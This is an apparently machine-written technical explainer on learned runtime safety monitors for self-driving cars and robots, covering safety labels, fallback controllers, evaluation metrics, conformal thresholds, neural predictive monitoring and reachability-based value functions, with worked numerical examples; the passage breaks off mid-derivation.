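# Learned runtime safety monitors for autonomous vehicles and robots: how they are trained and deployed

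## What a learned safety monitor predicts and how it is judged

A runtime safety monitor checks an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a robot arm, while it runs and scores how safe the system's current state is. In a learned monitor, a neural network trained on examples marked safe or unsafe produces the score. The monitor is separate from the software that controls the car or arm and runs alongside it. When the score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises a warning, which may alert a person, hand control to a simpler controller or change the next command.

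Engineers want such a check because much driving and robot software is itself learned, and nobody can verify it completely before release. Exact safety checks are usually too slow to run during operation. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, describe using a slow but trustworthy procedure to label many example states in advance, then training a network on those labels so that it can predict the label for a state in a single fast pass. Other developers take their labels from simulated collisions, from moments when a human driver took over, or from recordings of robots failing at a task. In every case the network only approximates the labels, so a learned monitor makes mistakes of its own.

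*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) studies an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway, an example that illustrates most of the terms used here. The watched system, whose safety the monitor predicts, consists of the aircraft, a camera, a network that uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller that steers it back. The safety property is that the aircraft stays within 5 metres of the centreline, and the failure set is the set of states that violate this property. The paper expresses the property as a number, the distance from the centreline in metres minus 5, and counts zero or above as a violation. An aircraft 3 metres off scores −2, and one 6 metres off scores +1. The horizon is how far ahead the monitor predicts, in seconds or time steps. The safety label for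 a given moment is the ground truth for training and testing the monitor. Here the label is "unsafe" if the number reaches zero at any point within the horizon.

A monitor seldom has access to the full state and must rely on partial, noisy observations. One camera frame shows where a pedestrian is but gives little information about her speed. For this kind of reason, Cairoli and colleagues give their monitors a sequence of past observations instead of a single one. The label describes whether the whole system is safe, not whether the network inside it is correct. Sharifi and colleagues mention a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. A detector of perception errors should raise an alarm in that case, but a safety monitor should not.

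### Three meanings of "unsafe"

"Unsafe" can mean that a system has already failed, that it will fail under its current controller, or that no controller could prevent it from failing. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that it cannot steer around, and can brake at 5 m/s². Once it starts braking, it needs $v^2/2a = 400/10 = 40$ metres to stop. But its controller waits one second before braking, during which the car travels 20 metres, so it needs 60 metres in total.

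| Distance to the obstacle | Collision now? | Outcome under the car's own controller | Outcome if the car brakes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | No | Stops 10 m short | Stops 30 m short |
| 50 m | No | Hits at 10 m/s | Stops 10 m short |
| 35 m | No | Hits at about 16 m/s | Hits at about 7 m/s |

At 50 metres the car has not failed and could still avoid failing, but it will fail if it carries on as it is. By 35 metres failure is certain, although it has not happened yet.

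Control theory has names for these regions. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a safe set as a region from which some control policy can keep the system out of the failure set for all future time, and warns that being outside the failure set is not enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) also uses the example of a car and a wall, and calls the states outside both sets "inevitable collision" states. For the car above, at 20 m/s, these begin 40 metres from the wall. The paper adds that safety can only be defined for a system together with its controller, which is where the 60-metre figure comes from.

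The meaning a developer picks affects the training data. Recorded runs show what happened under the controller that was driving at the time. If an update cuts the car's delay from one second to 0.2 seconds, the car needs only 44 metres to stop instead of 60, and every "unsafe" label between those distances is now wrong. Labels for unavoidable failure remain correct after such an update, but producing them requires working out what the best possible action would have achieved, which takes a model of the system or a great many trials.

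The horizon changes the labels too. From 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle after three seconds, one of delay and two of braking. The 50-metre state therefore counts as safe with a two-second horizon and unsafe with a four-second one. Only half a second is left for a rescue, because the car then passes the 40-metre mark. A warning at 50 metres is early enough for an automatic brake but too late for a person who takes a second to react.

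### From observation to response

A monitor's input may be raw sensor data, internal signals such as the activations of the watched network, or the actions that the watched system plans to take. Commercial arrangements often determine which of these a monitor can use. Sharifi and colleagues point out that companies that assemble autonomous systems buy learned components from suppliers and frequently have neither the network's weights nor its training data, so their monitor must rely on the component's outputs. A monitor that receives planned actions can check them before the system carries them out. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) allows for this by defining the monitor as a function that takes a state and possibly an intended action and returns a safety margin.

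The number the monitor returns, called the score, can be a probability of failure, an estimated distance from failure, or a measure of how unusual the input looks. These are not interchangeable. For example, the monitor in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) detects unusual inputs, and it sometimes triggered an intervention when the system would have stayed within its safety limits without one. A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. If higher scores mean more danger, lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms.

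The monitor issues a warning when its score exceeds the threshold. Some monitors also output an explanation, which gives the reason for the warning or identifies what has gone wrong, such as a cyclist behind a parked van or a cup that has slipped from the gripper. An automatic brake does not need the explanation, but it is useful to a person who must take over or a robot that must plan a recovery.

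The simplest response to a monitor's warning is to alert a human, but this works only if the human can act. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up" and the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system projects a recovery manoeuvre against a terrain map and contains no learned network.

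The F-16 system belongs to a family of designs known as Simplex, in which the response is to switch controllers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe a Simplex system as having an unverified high-performance controller, a verified fallback that is slower or clumsier, and a decision module that lets the first controller run only while the fallback could still recover the system. How late the switch can come depends on how good the fallback is. If a car's fallback brakes gently, at 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so switching with only 45 metres left is too late. Engineers therefore estimate the region from which the fallback can recover. An estimate that is too large is dangerous, and one that is too small causes unnecessary switches away from the better controller.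 On a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitating demonstrations, Jäger and colleagues kept the robot safe with a decision module that took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

Their guarantee depends on a region computed in advance. Using a learned monitor instead weakens that guarantee, because the decision to trigger the fallback is unverified, even though the fallback itself may still be verified. Hsu and colleagues state that filters built on neural-network monitors come with no guarantees. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) lists takeover by a human expert and steering to a predefined recovery region as possible fallbacks, and treats the design of a good fallback as an open research problem. Handover logic also has its own faults, which the algorithmic safety literature tends to neglect,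 according to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Part of that logic is deciding when to hand control back. Some systems do so as soon as the state looks safe again, while others keep the fallback active until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

A system can alter the action instead of switching. At every control step, an optimiser looks for the command closest to the intended one that still satisfies a safety constraint, so a car that was going to accelerate might simply accelerate less. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to human racing drivers. Its filter intervened more smoothly and left drivers with a stronger sense of control than one that overrides them only at the last moment. Researchers disagree about whether altering actions is smoother in general. Hobbs and colleagues recommend it to fix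 the jerky back-and-forth that switching can cause. Jäger and colleagues find the same jerkiness in filters that alter actions, because the constraint keeps turning on and off near the boundary of the safe region. They also object to having to run an optimiser in every control period.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a test set has 1,000 video frames, and 100 of them are unsafe, meaning that a failure follows within the horizon. A monitor flags 80 of the unsafe frames and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Its recall, the share of unsafe frames that it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of safe frames that it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. Precision falls as failures become rarer. The monitor's accuracy is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a monitor would score by never issuing a warning.

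All of these figures depend on the threshold. To compare monitors across all thresholds, researchers plot recall against false positive rate as the threshold varies and measure the area under this ROC curve, called the ROC-AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe frame scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ROC-AUC can make a monitor look more useful than it is, because a car can only operate where false alarms are very rare, and most of the area lies at higher false positive rates. It also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a monitor is well calibrated, about a fifth of the frames it scores 0.2 precede a failure. Halving all its scores would make the predicted probabilities too low but wouldn't change the ROC-AUC, because the frames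 would stay in the same order.

Lead time is the time between the first correct warning and the failure. A longer lead time is better only up to a point. For the F-16 system, engineers asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From this they derived a rule that an intervention is not a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds are left to act. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Frame-level rates don't directly show how often false alarms would happen. At ten frames per second, a false positive rate of 1% means a falsely flagged frame every ten seconds on average.

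*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures based on consequences instead of frame counts. Each compares the safety or task progress of two versions of the system after they receive the same inputs.

- Safety Gain is the average safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it. Accuracy gives equal credit for every correct frame, whereas this measure gives credit only for harm that the monitor removes.
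- Residual Hazard is the safety that perfect perception would achieve minus the safety of the monitored system. It shows how much danger remains, which a high accuracy can conceal.
- Availability Cost is the task progress without the monitor minus the progress with it. It puts a price on false alarms in terms of what the system is for.

If all missed errors are equally harmful and all false alarms are equally disruptive, the three measures reduce, after rescaling, to recall, the false negative rate (the share of unsafe cases missed) and the false positive rate. They add information when the consequences vary. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, most of them with a fault such as smoke, sun flare or noise in the camera image. The monitor consisted of two hand-written checks and stopped the car whenever either one fired. It did well when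 judged frame by frame on whether it caught the pedestrian detector's errors. The published figures imply a recall of about 76% and a false positive rate of about 9%. In terms of what happened to the car, it prevented half of the accidents, which occurred in 15% of the runs, and cut the time the car spent driving by 80%. Part of that lost driving time was due to the set-up, in which the car never moved off again after a stop, so one early false alarm kept it stationary for the rest of the run. A real vehicle whose fallback is to stop and wait for help would have the same problem.

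False alarms can reduce safety. In a second test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and the monitor sometimes rejected a good site when no other was available. The Safety Gain could be negative on those images. A related measure, coverage, is the share of the unmonitored system's crashes that the monitor would prevent.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

A threshold that worked on old data may give a different error rate on new data, and engineers would like some assurance about that rate before deployment. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the usual version, split conformal prediction. Engineers train the network on one part of the data and use a separate part, the calibration data, to set the threshold.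 With $n$ calibration scores and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest score.

To set a robot monitor's threshold, for example, engineers might collect 99 successful rollouts (complete recorded runs of a task) that the network has not trained on and record the monitor's highest score in each. They tolerate false alarms in 10% of successful rollouts, so $\alpha = 0.1$, and since $0.9 \times 100 = 90$, they set the threshold at the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. A new successful rollout adds a hundredth score. If this rollout is the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, counting from the smallest. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 91st or higher, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 100.

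The guarantee does not depend on how good the network is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that it holds even when the score is random noise, though the result is then useless. A monitor with random scores would flag 10% of the successful rollouts and 10% of the failed ones. Calibrating on successful rollouts limits false alarms but does not guarantee any level of recall. To limit missed failures, engineers need calibration scores from failed rollouts, which are usually harder to get. With 99 such scores, a threshold at the 10th smallest would miss about one failure in ten.

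The test score is "no different in kind" from the calibration scores when all the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent rollouts under the same conditions satisfy this requirement, but consecutive frames from one drive do not, because each frame depends on the one before, as Cairoli and colleagues note. The example therefore takes one score per rollout. Exchangeability also fails under distribution shift, when the conditions a system meets in use differ from those it was prepared for. *Robust Validation* (2020) points out that the guarantee fails even if only the mix of inputs changes, and *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that calibration scores must represent those the system will meet after deployment. Ninety-nine rollouts collected in a laboratory therefore do not calibrate a monitor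 for use in a kitchen.

Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed rate is an average over all the situations in the data. If a fifth of a delivery robot's runs are at night, an overall false alarm rate of 10% could mean 5% by day and 30% at night.

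## Labels computed from a model of the system

The car in the braking example had only one manoeuvre, so a short formula could determine whether it would hit the obstacle. Most machines switch between several behaviours, and no single formula covers them all. But if engineers have a mathematical model of the machine, a program can explore what the model might do from any state and label the state accordingly. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues trained small neural networks on such labels in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018). Several of them then developed the method into neural predictive monitoring, which also estimates which of the network's predictions are likely to be wrong.

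### Hybrid automata and their labels

A hybrid automaton models a system that combines continuous motion with sudden switches. It has modes, equations for how quantities such as speed change within each mode, and rules for when the system may jump from one mode to another. One example in Phan and colleagues' paper is a cruise controller with six modes. One mode brings the car smoothly to the set speed, another accelerates, and the other four brake with different strengths. A state of this automaton consists of the current mode and three numbers: the gap between the actual and the set speed, the controller's accumulated error, and a clock value.

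To label states, developers choose a set of unsafe states and a time bound, which serves as the horizon. A state is positive if the automaton could reach an unsafe state from it within that time, and negative otherwise. For the cruise controller, "unsafe" means travelling at least 1 m/s below the set speed, and the bound is 10 seconds, so the label concerns poor speed control, not collisions. This automaton is nondeterministic, so the same state can lead to several futures, and one unsafe future is enough to make the state positive. Because the automaton includes the controller, a positive label means the system could fail under its own controller, not that failure is unavoidable.

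If each state has only one future, a simulation determines the label. For nondeterministic automata, Phan and colleagues use dReal, a program that solves logical constraints containing nonlinear equations. They first use it to try to prove that no path from the state leads to an unsafe state, which would make the label negative. If that fails, they try to prove that the label is positive. Both attempts can fail because dReal has limited precision. They planned to label such states positive, but none occurred in their tests. Other verification tools also leave some cases open, as Cairoli and colleagues explain in their 2023 tutorial. Some tools search for a path to failure, but finding none does not prove that the state is safe. Others overestimate the reachable region, so an overlap with the unsafe states may not be real. The tutorial's rule is to treat every "unknown" pessimistically.

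These checks are too slow for a moving vehicle. In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (2021), Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues report that dReal took about 90 seconds to label 100 cruise-control states, or 0.9 seconds each. A car at 20 m/s travels 18 metres in 0.9 seconds. For a model of three connected water tanks, dReal needed about 2.4 seconds per state. The trained monitor took about 2 milliseconds in both cases, including a check on its own reliability.

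### Training the network

Phan and colleagues sampled their training states in three ways. Uniform sampling gives every state outside the unsafe set the same chance of being chosen. If failures are rare, this produces few positive examples, so balanced sampling collects equal numbers of positive and negative examples. It finds positive states by starting from an unsafe state and running the automaton backwards. Dynamics-aware sampling simulates the system from its usual starting states and picks states according to how often the system visits them.

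The main network has three hidden layers of ten neurons each, or fewer than 300 adjustable parameters for the cruise controller. Training on 20,000 labelled states took between 2 and 19 seconds. The best network for each of six benchmarks matched the computed labels on 99.25% to 99.98% of 10,000 new states. Systems with many variables needed more examples. On a helicopter model with 29 variables, accuracy was 98.49% after 20,000 examples and 99.92% after a million. Copying the label of the nearest training state was right only 67% of the time on the helicopter, so the network was doing more than looking up similar cases.

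The published false negative rates, from 0 to 0.33%, may understate how often the networks miss unsafe states, because Phan and colleagues divide the number of misses by the number of all test states, not just the unsafe ones. Suppose a network misses 10 unsafe states in a test set of 10,000, a rate of 0.1%. If half of the test states are unsafe, its recall is 99.8%, but if only 100 are, its recall is 90%.

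Developers can reduce these misses by lowering the threshold. In a model of a nerve cell's electrical spikes, moving it from 0.5 to 0.06 removed every miss in the test set but reduced accuracy by 0.37 percentage points. Phan and colleagues also searched for unsafe states that the network marked as safe, then retrained the network on those states. On three benchmarks, the search found no more of them after five to ten rounds. On a model of a car engine's fuel control, it still found about 70 misses per round. After 150 rounds, the share of missed states had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15%, while false alarms had risen from 0.48% to 2.89% of all test states.

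### Rejecting doubtful predictions

A network's 99.8% accuracy doesn't identify which 0.2% of its predictions are wrong, so neural predictive monitoring uses conformal prediction to look for them. It scores each pair of a state and a label as 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to that label, so a high score means that the label fits the state badly. For each state in the calibration set, the method collects the score of the true label.

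For a new state, the monitor scores both labels. If the network gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03 for "unsafe" and 0.97 for "safe". Suppose that, of 999 calibration scores, 200 are higher than 0.03 and 4 are higher than 0.97. A label's p-value is the share of scores, including the new state's own, that are at least as high as the label's score. This is 201/1,000 = 0.201 for "unsafe" and 5/1,000 = 0.005 for "safe". With a tolerated error rate of 5%, the method keeps every label whose p-value exceeds 0.05, which here leaves only "unsafe".

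If the network gives "unsafe" a probability of only 0.6 for another state, the scores are 0.4 for "unsafe" and 0.6 for "safe". If 12 calibration scores exceed 0.4 and 8 exceed 0.6, the p-values are 0.013 and 0.009, and the method keeps neither label. An accurate network seldom produces such even probabilities, so both scores are unusually high compared with the calibration scores.

Bortolussi and colleagues call the larger p-value the credibility and 1 minus the smaller one the confidence. The first state has a credibility of 0.201 and a confidence of 0.995. The second has almost the same confidence, 0.991, but a credibility of only 0.013. A second, simpler classifier learns from the calibration states which combinations of the two values tend to accompany wrong predictions. Such errors are rare, so its training penalises a missed error more heavily than a needless rejection. While the system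 runs, this classifier rejects any prediction whose values fall on the error side of the boundary it has learned.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the monitor on six benchmarks with 10,000 states each and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Benchmark | What counts as unsafe | Network accuracy | Share of errors rejected | Share of all predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Leans more than 45° | 99.55% | 100% | 5.37% |
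| Artificial pancreas | Blood glucose at or below 3.9 mmol/L | 99.64% | 100% | 4.97% |
| Cruise controller | At least 1 m/s below set speed | 99.88% | 100% | 3.63% |
| Triple water tank | Any level outside its safe range | 99.81% | 100% | 4.40% |
| Helicopter | Altitude reaches zero | 99.43% | 97.21% | 6.12% |
| Spiking neuron | Voltage falls below resting range | 99.79% | 100% | 3.95% |

The rule caught almost every error but also rejected many correct predictions. For the cruise controller, it rejected about 363 predictions to catch 12 errors, or about 29 correct predictions for each wrong one. If a car met states like those in the test set and ran the monitor ten times a second, the monitor would reject a prediction about every three seconds. Bortolussi and colleagues leave open how the system should respond to a rejection, but suggest switching to a fail-safe mode or calling the exact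 checker. Doing either that often would slow the system down.

The rule also cannot detect an error when the network gives the wrong label a probability close to 1. With only two labels, credibility and confidence both depend only on the network's output probability, so such an error looks the same as a correct prediction. The high detection rates therefore show that these networks' errors lay mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where the probabilities are less extreme. The conformal guarantee does not cover these measured rates, because it applies to the sets of labels and not to the rejection rule.

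The researchers also tried Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty by treating the network's weights as random. These rejected 86% or 95% of errors on average, depending on the training method, compared with 99.5% for the conformal version. They were slower and needed careful tuning for each benchmark.

### Retraining on rejected states

Rejected states show where the network needs more examples, so Bortolussi and colleagues use them for active learning, in which a program chooses which new examples to label instead of taking them at random. They draw a pool of 100,000 unlabelled states, run the monitor on them, and send only the rejected ones to the exact checker to be labelled. They then divide the newly labelled states between the training and calibration sets and retrain both the network and the rejection rule.

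When a network is very accurate, most calibration scores are close to zero, so a tiny change in a new state's score can change its credibility a lot. The rule then rejects many states that the network handles well. A preliminary round reduces this problem by adding a first batch of rejected states to the calibration set. This provides more scores above zero and makes credibility less sensitive to small changes, so the rule is more precise when it picks the states for retraining.

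In one run on the cruise controller, active learning cut the number of errors from 15 to 4 in 10,000 and the rejection rate from 3.46% to 0.51%. Adding the same number of random states instead left 12 errors and raised the rejection rate to 5.15%. The gains were smaller on the helicopter, where errors fell from 79 to 51 and rejections from 6.75% to 4.52%, but the share of errors caught also fell, from 96% to 94%. A larger pool of states may help with a system that has so many variables. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues drew 500,000 helicopter states in the original 2019 version of the method, *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, and cut the rejection rate from 9.88% to 2.74%.

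Retraining does not preserve the conformal guarantee, although both papers state that it does because the training and calibration sets receive new states in the same way. After active learning, the calibration set contains an unusually large share of difficult states, so it no longer resembles the states that the system meets. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) also conclude in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* that the guarantee is lost. In their experiments, the label sets nevertheless contained the true label more often after retraining, about 97% of the time or more instead of 95%. Engineers who need the formal guarantee could calibrate the retrained network on a fresh random sample.

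### Predicting from noisy measurements

The monitors described so far receive the exact state. Cairoli and colleagues replaced it with a short history of noisy, incomplete measurements. The monitor for the pendulum receives the pendulum's measured energy but not its angle, and the monitor for the helicopter receives only the measured altitude.

One study compared two designs. The end-to-end design uses a single network to map the measurements directly to a label. The two-step design uses one network to reconstruct the sequence of states and another to classify that sequence. The classifier first trains on true states, but in use it receives reconstructed states that contain errors, so a final stage of training adjusts both networks together.

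Cairoli and colleagues first trained and tested the designs on sequences with independently chosen starting states. They then used overlapping sequences cut from longer runs, which are closer to what a monitor receives in operation. The table gives accuracy, with the share of rejected predictions in brackets.

| Benchmark | End-to-end, independent | Two-step, independent | End-to-end, overlapping | Two-step, overlapping |
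|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 96.27% (27.32%) | 98.42% (10.01%) | 94.17% (31.74%) | 91.47% (30.81%) |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.19% (5.75%) | 99.68% (3.51%) | 98.97% (7.97%) | 98.33% (9.89%) |
| Triple water tank | 98.93% (7.45%) | 98.93% (10.46%) | 96.95% (16.84%) | 95.74% (23.52%) |
| Enzyme reactions | 98.88% (7.39%) | 99.24% (6.11%) | 98.99% (7.18%) | 99.26% (5.37%) |
| Helicopter | 99.63% (8.47%) | 99.84% (4.03%) | 99.57% (3.89%) | 99.64% (3.84%) |

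The paper favours the two-step design, and the results on independent sequences support that choice. The two-step design trains on the true states as well as the labels, which gives it more information, and it also outputs an estimate of the state. For the pendulum, that estimate had an average relative error of about 2%, against 20% for a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating states from noisy readings. On overlapping sequences, however, the end-to-end design was more accurate on the pendulum, the oscillators, the water tanks and the spiking neuron (94.96% against 90.37% for the neuron). Accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to choose the two-step design for a system that will run continuously.

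The designs run at similar speeds. Each prediction takes less than a microsecond on a graphics processor, but computing confidence and credibility takes 0.3 to 2 milliseconds. Training takes about 15 minutes for the end-to-end network and 40 minutes for the two-step version.

Overlapping sequences also break the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires, but the sets of labels still contained the true label 93% to 96% of the time, against a target of 95%. A change in the sensors had a larger effect. When Cairoli and colleagues increased the measurement noise in the water-tank model, accuracy fell and rejections rose. They propose using a rise in rejections as a sign that something has changed. But the rule also caught a smaller share of the network's errors, so it became less reliable as those errors became more common.

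### Predicting the size of the margin

A yes-or-no label does not distinguish a near miss from a run that stays well clear of danger. The quantitative version of neural predictive monitoring predicts how strongly the system will meet or break a requirement. Developers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The logic defines a number for each run, called its robustness, that measures this strength. Robustness is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it.

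Suppose a robot must always stay more than 2 metres from the centre of one obstacle and more than 3 metres from the centre of another during the next ten seconds. Its closest approaches are 5 metres from the first centre and 3.4 metres from the second. Because the requirement says "always", the calculation uses the worst moment for each obstacle, which gives margins of 3 and 0.4 metres. The robot must satisfy both conditions, so the robustness is the smaller margin, 0.4 metres. Any disturbance that moves the robot by less than that won't make it violate the requirement. For a requirement such as "eventually reach the charging dock", the calculation uses the best moment instead. Cairoli and colleagues also describe a version that measures how far events could shift in time without changing whether the requirement is met.

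If each state has only one possible future, a network can learn to predict the robustness of that future directly. Random influences such as gusts of wind make the same state lead to a range of robustness values, so developers simulate many runs from each training state and calculate the robustness of each run. The network then learns to predict a chosen quantile of the results, such as the value that 95% of runs exceed.

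In *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2023) use conformal prediction to correct the learned quantiles, so the monitor can output a guaranteed range without running simulations during operation. The correction compares predicted ranges with held-out outcomes and adjusts their width until they contain the required share. If the network predicts a robustness between 0.3 and 2.1, for example, and the correction adds 0.2 at each end, the range becomes 0.1 to 2.3. The whole range is above zero, so the monitor predicts that the system will meet the requirement. If the network had predicted a lower end of 0.1, the corrected range would have included negative values, and a cautious system would issue a warning. The researchers can also combine monitors for simple requirements into one for a compound requirement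 without retraining them or losing the guarantee. They tested the method on four simulated random processes.

### Average guarantees

A conformal guarantee is an average over the sampled states, so it can hold even if the monitor misses every unsafe state. If only 2% of states are unsafe, a monitor that always outputs "safe" satisfies a 95% guarantee. Cairoli and colleagues describe a remedy, label-conditional conformal prediction, which compares a new state with calibration states of one label at a time. With a tolerated error rate of 5%, the method would wrongly exclude the label "unsafe" for at most 5% of unsafe states on average. These errors could still all come from one kind of situation, such as hard braking downhill.

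Measured accuracy also depends heavily on which states are sampled. Phan and colleagues found that the cruise-control network made 5 errors in 10,000 on uniformly sampled states. Another network, trained partly on states that the automaton visits when it runs, made 86 on states of that kind. For the engine model, the same change in test states came with a fall from 332 errors to none. A benchmark's error count on one kind of state doesn't predict its count on the other, so developers need to test on the states they expect in use.

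*Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) addresses the weakness of average guarantees. Conditional validity means a guarantee holds for particular states or groups of states, not only for the whole population.

### Errors in the model

The accuracy figures compare the network with labels from a model, so they do not measure whether the model is right. The braking car needed 60 metres to stop at an assumed deceleration of 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs 70 metres. A network that reproduced every label would label every state between 60 and 70 metres safe, and the car would crash from each of them. Conformal prediction would not detect the mistake, because the calibration labels come from the same model.

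Developers can allow for some of this uncertainty. They can use a nondeterministic model that includes every deceleration from 4 to 5 m/s² and label a state positive if any of them leads to a crash, though this causes more false alarms on dry roads. They can also give the network the uncertain quantity as an extra input. Phan and colleagues tried this with the spiking neuron, varying constants in its equations by up to 50% either way. Accuracy was 99.7% with two varying constants and about 98% with three to five. But a car using such a network would have to measure the road's grip while driving.

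Both remedies require developers to know what might vary and to have equations for its effects. All the benchmarks are simulations, and the monitors receive a few physical quantities or noisy readings of them, not camera images. Engineers can compute labels for a water tank from its equations, but they have no comparable model of a pedestrian deciding whether to cross a busy street.

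## Robot monitors that predict when failure can no longer be avoided

Labels from a hybrid automaton describe what could happen under the controller it contains, whereas labels for unavoidable failure must account for every possible action. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard way to compute the latter. It also gives an action that keeps the system safe in every state where failure is still avoidable. The classical method needs equations for the system's motion, but in 2025 researchers extended it to robot arms that work from camera images by replacing the equations with a learned model.

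### From the failure set to the value function

Engineers first choose a function $h$ that gives every state a margin, which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For collisions, the margin can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value $V(s)$ is the lowest margin the system will ever reach from state $s$ if it takes the best possible actions. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The value satisfies the equation

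$$V(s) = \min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\},$$

where $a$ is an action and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows it. The lowest margin from now on is either the present margin or the lowest margin from the next state on, whichever is smaller. The maximum means that the system picks the action with the best prospects.

Because $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, a program starts with $V = h$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until $V$ stops changing. Suppose a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, and the margin is the distance in centimetres from the nearest sweet to the bag's opening, or −1 for a spill.

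| State | Possible next states | Margin $h$ | $V$ after round 1 | $V$ after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bag lies flat | A or B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: bag slightly tilted | A or C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: sweets sliding | D | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| D: sweets at the opening | E | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| E: sweets on the table | E | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first round, D takes the value of E, because E is the only state that can follow it. In the second round, C takes the new value of D. A third round changes nothing. States C and D are therefore unsafe, although nothing has spilled yet. B remains safe because the arm can still lower the bag. If the controller always kept lifting, B would lead to C, and A and B would also end up with negative values.

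The same calculation produces a fallback, which takes the action that leads to the highest value. In state B, it lowers the bag.

In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) derives a formula for the value when a vehicle is braking towards a wall: the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. The car from the first section, travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², has a value of 10 metres when it is 50 metres away and −5 metres when it is 35 metres away. Most systems have no such formula, so a program stores the value at every point of a grid. With 100 points for each variable, a system with six variables needs a trillion entries. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables, and each new arrangement of obstacles needs a new calculation.

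### Replacing the equations with a world model

A camera image contains tens of thousands of numbers, and nobody has good equations for how sweets slide inside a soft bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both the state and the equations with a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. This world model supplies the function $f$ in the value equation, whereas other monitors use world models to forecast events and then evaluate the forecast.

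For the bag experiment, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs of a robot arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 an operator picked up the bag without spilling, and in 150 the operator spilled sweets. They then marked the images that showed a failure. They did not have to judge whether a spill was about to happen, which is much harder to see.

A small classifier learns the margin $h$ from these labels. Training penalizes safe images that score below a small positive number $\delta$ and failure images that score above $-\delta$. The margin separates failures from other states but has no physical unit.

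Reinforcement learning then spreads the failure labels backwards in time. The algorithm encodes a recorded image and tries out actions inside the world model, so the robot does not have to spill anything during this stage. It adjusts a network called the critic until the critic's values satisfy the equation as closely as possible. A second network, the actor, learns which action leads to the highest value. As in the table, a visible spill first lowers the value of the states just before it and then the value of earlier ones. In a test with a simulated car, the researchers limited each imagined run to 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the recorded data.

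To make this training converge, they use a discounted version of the equation:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}.$$

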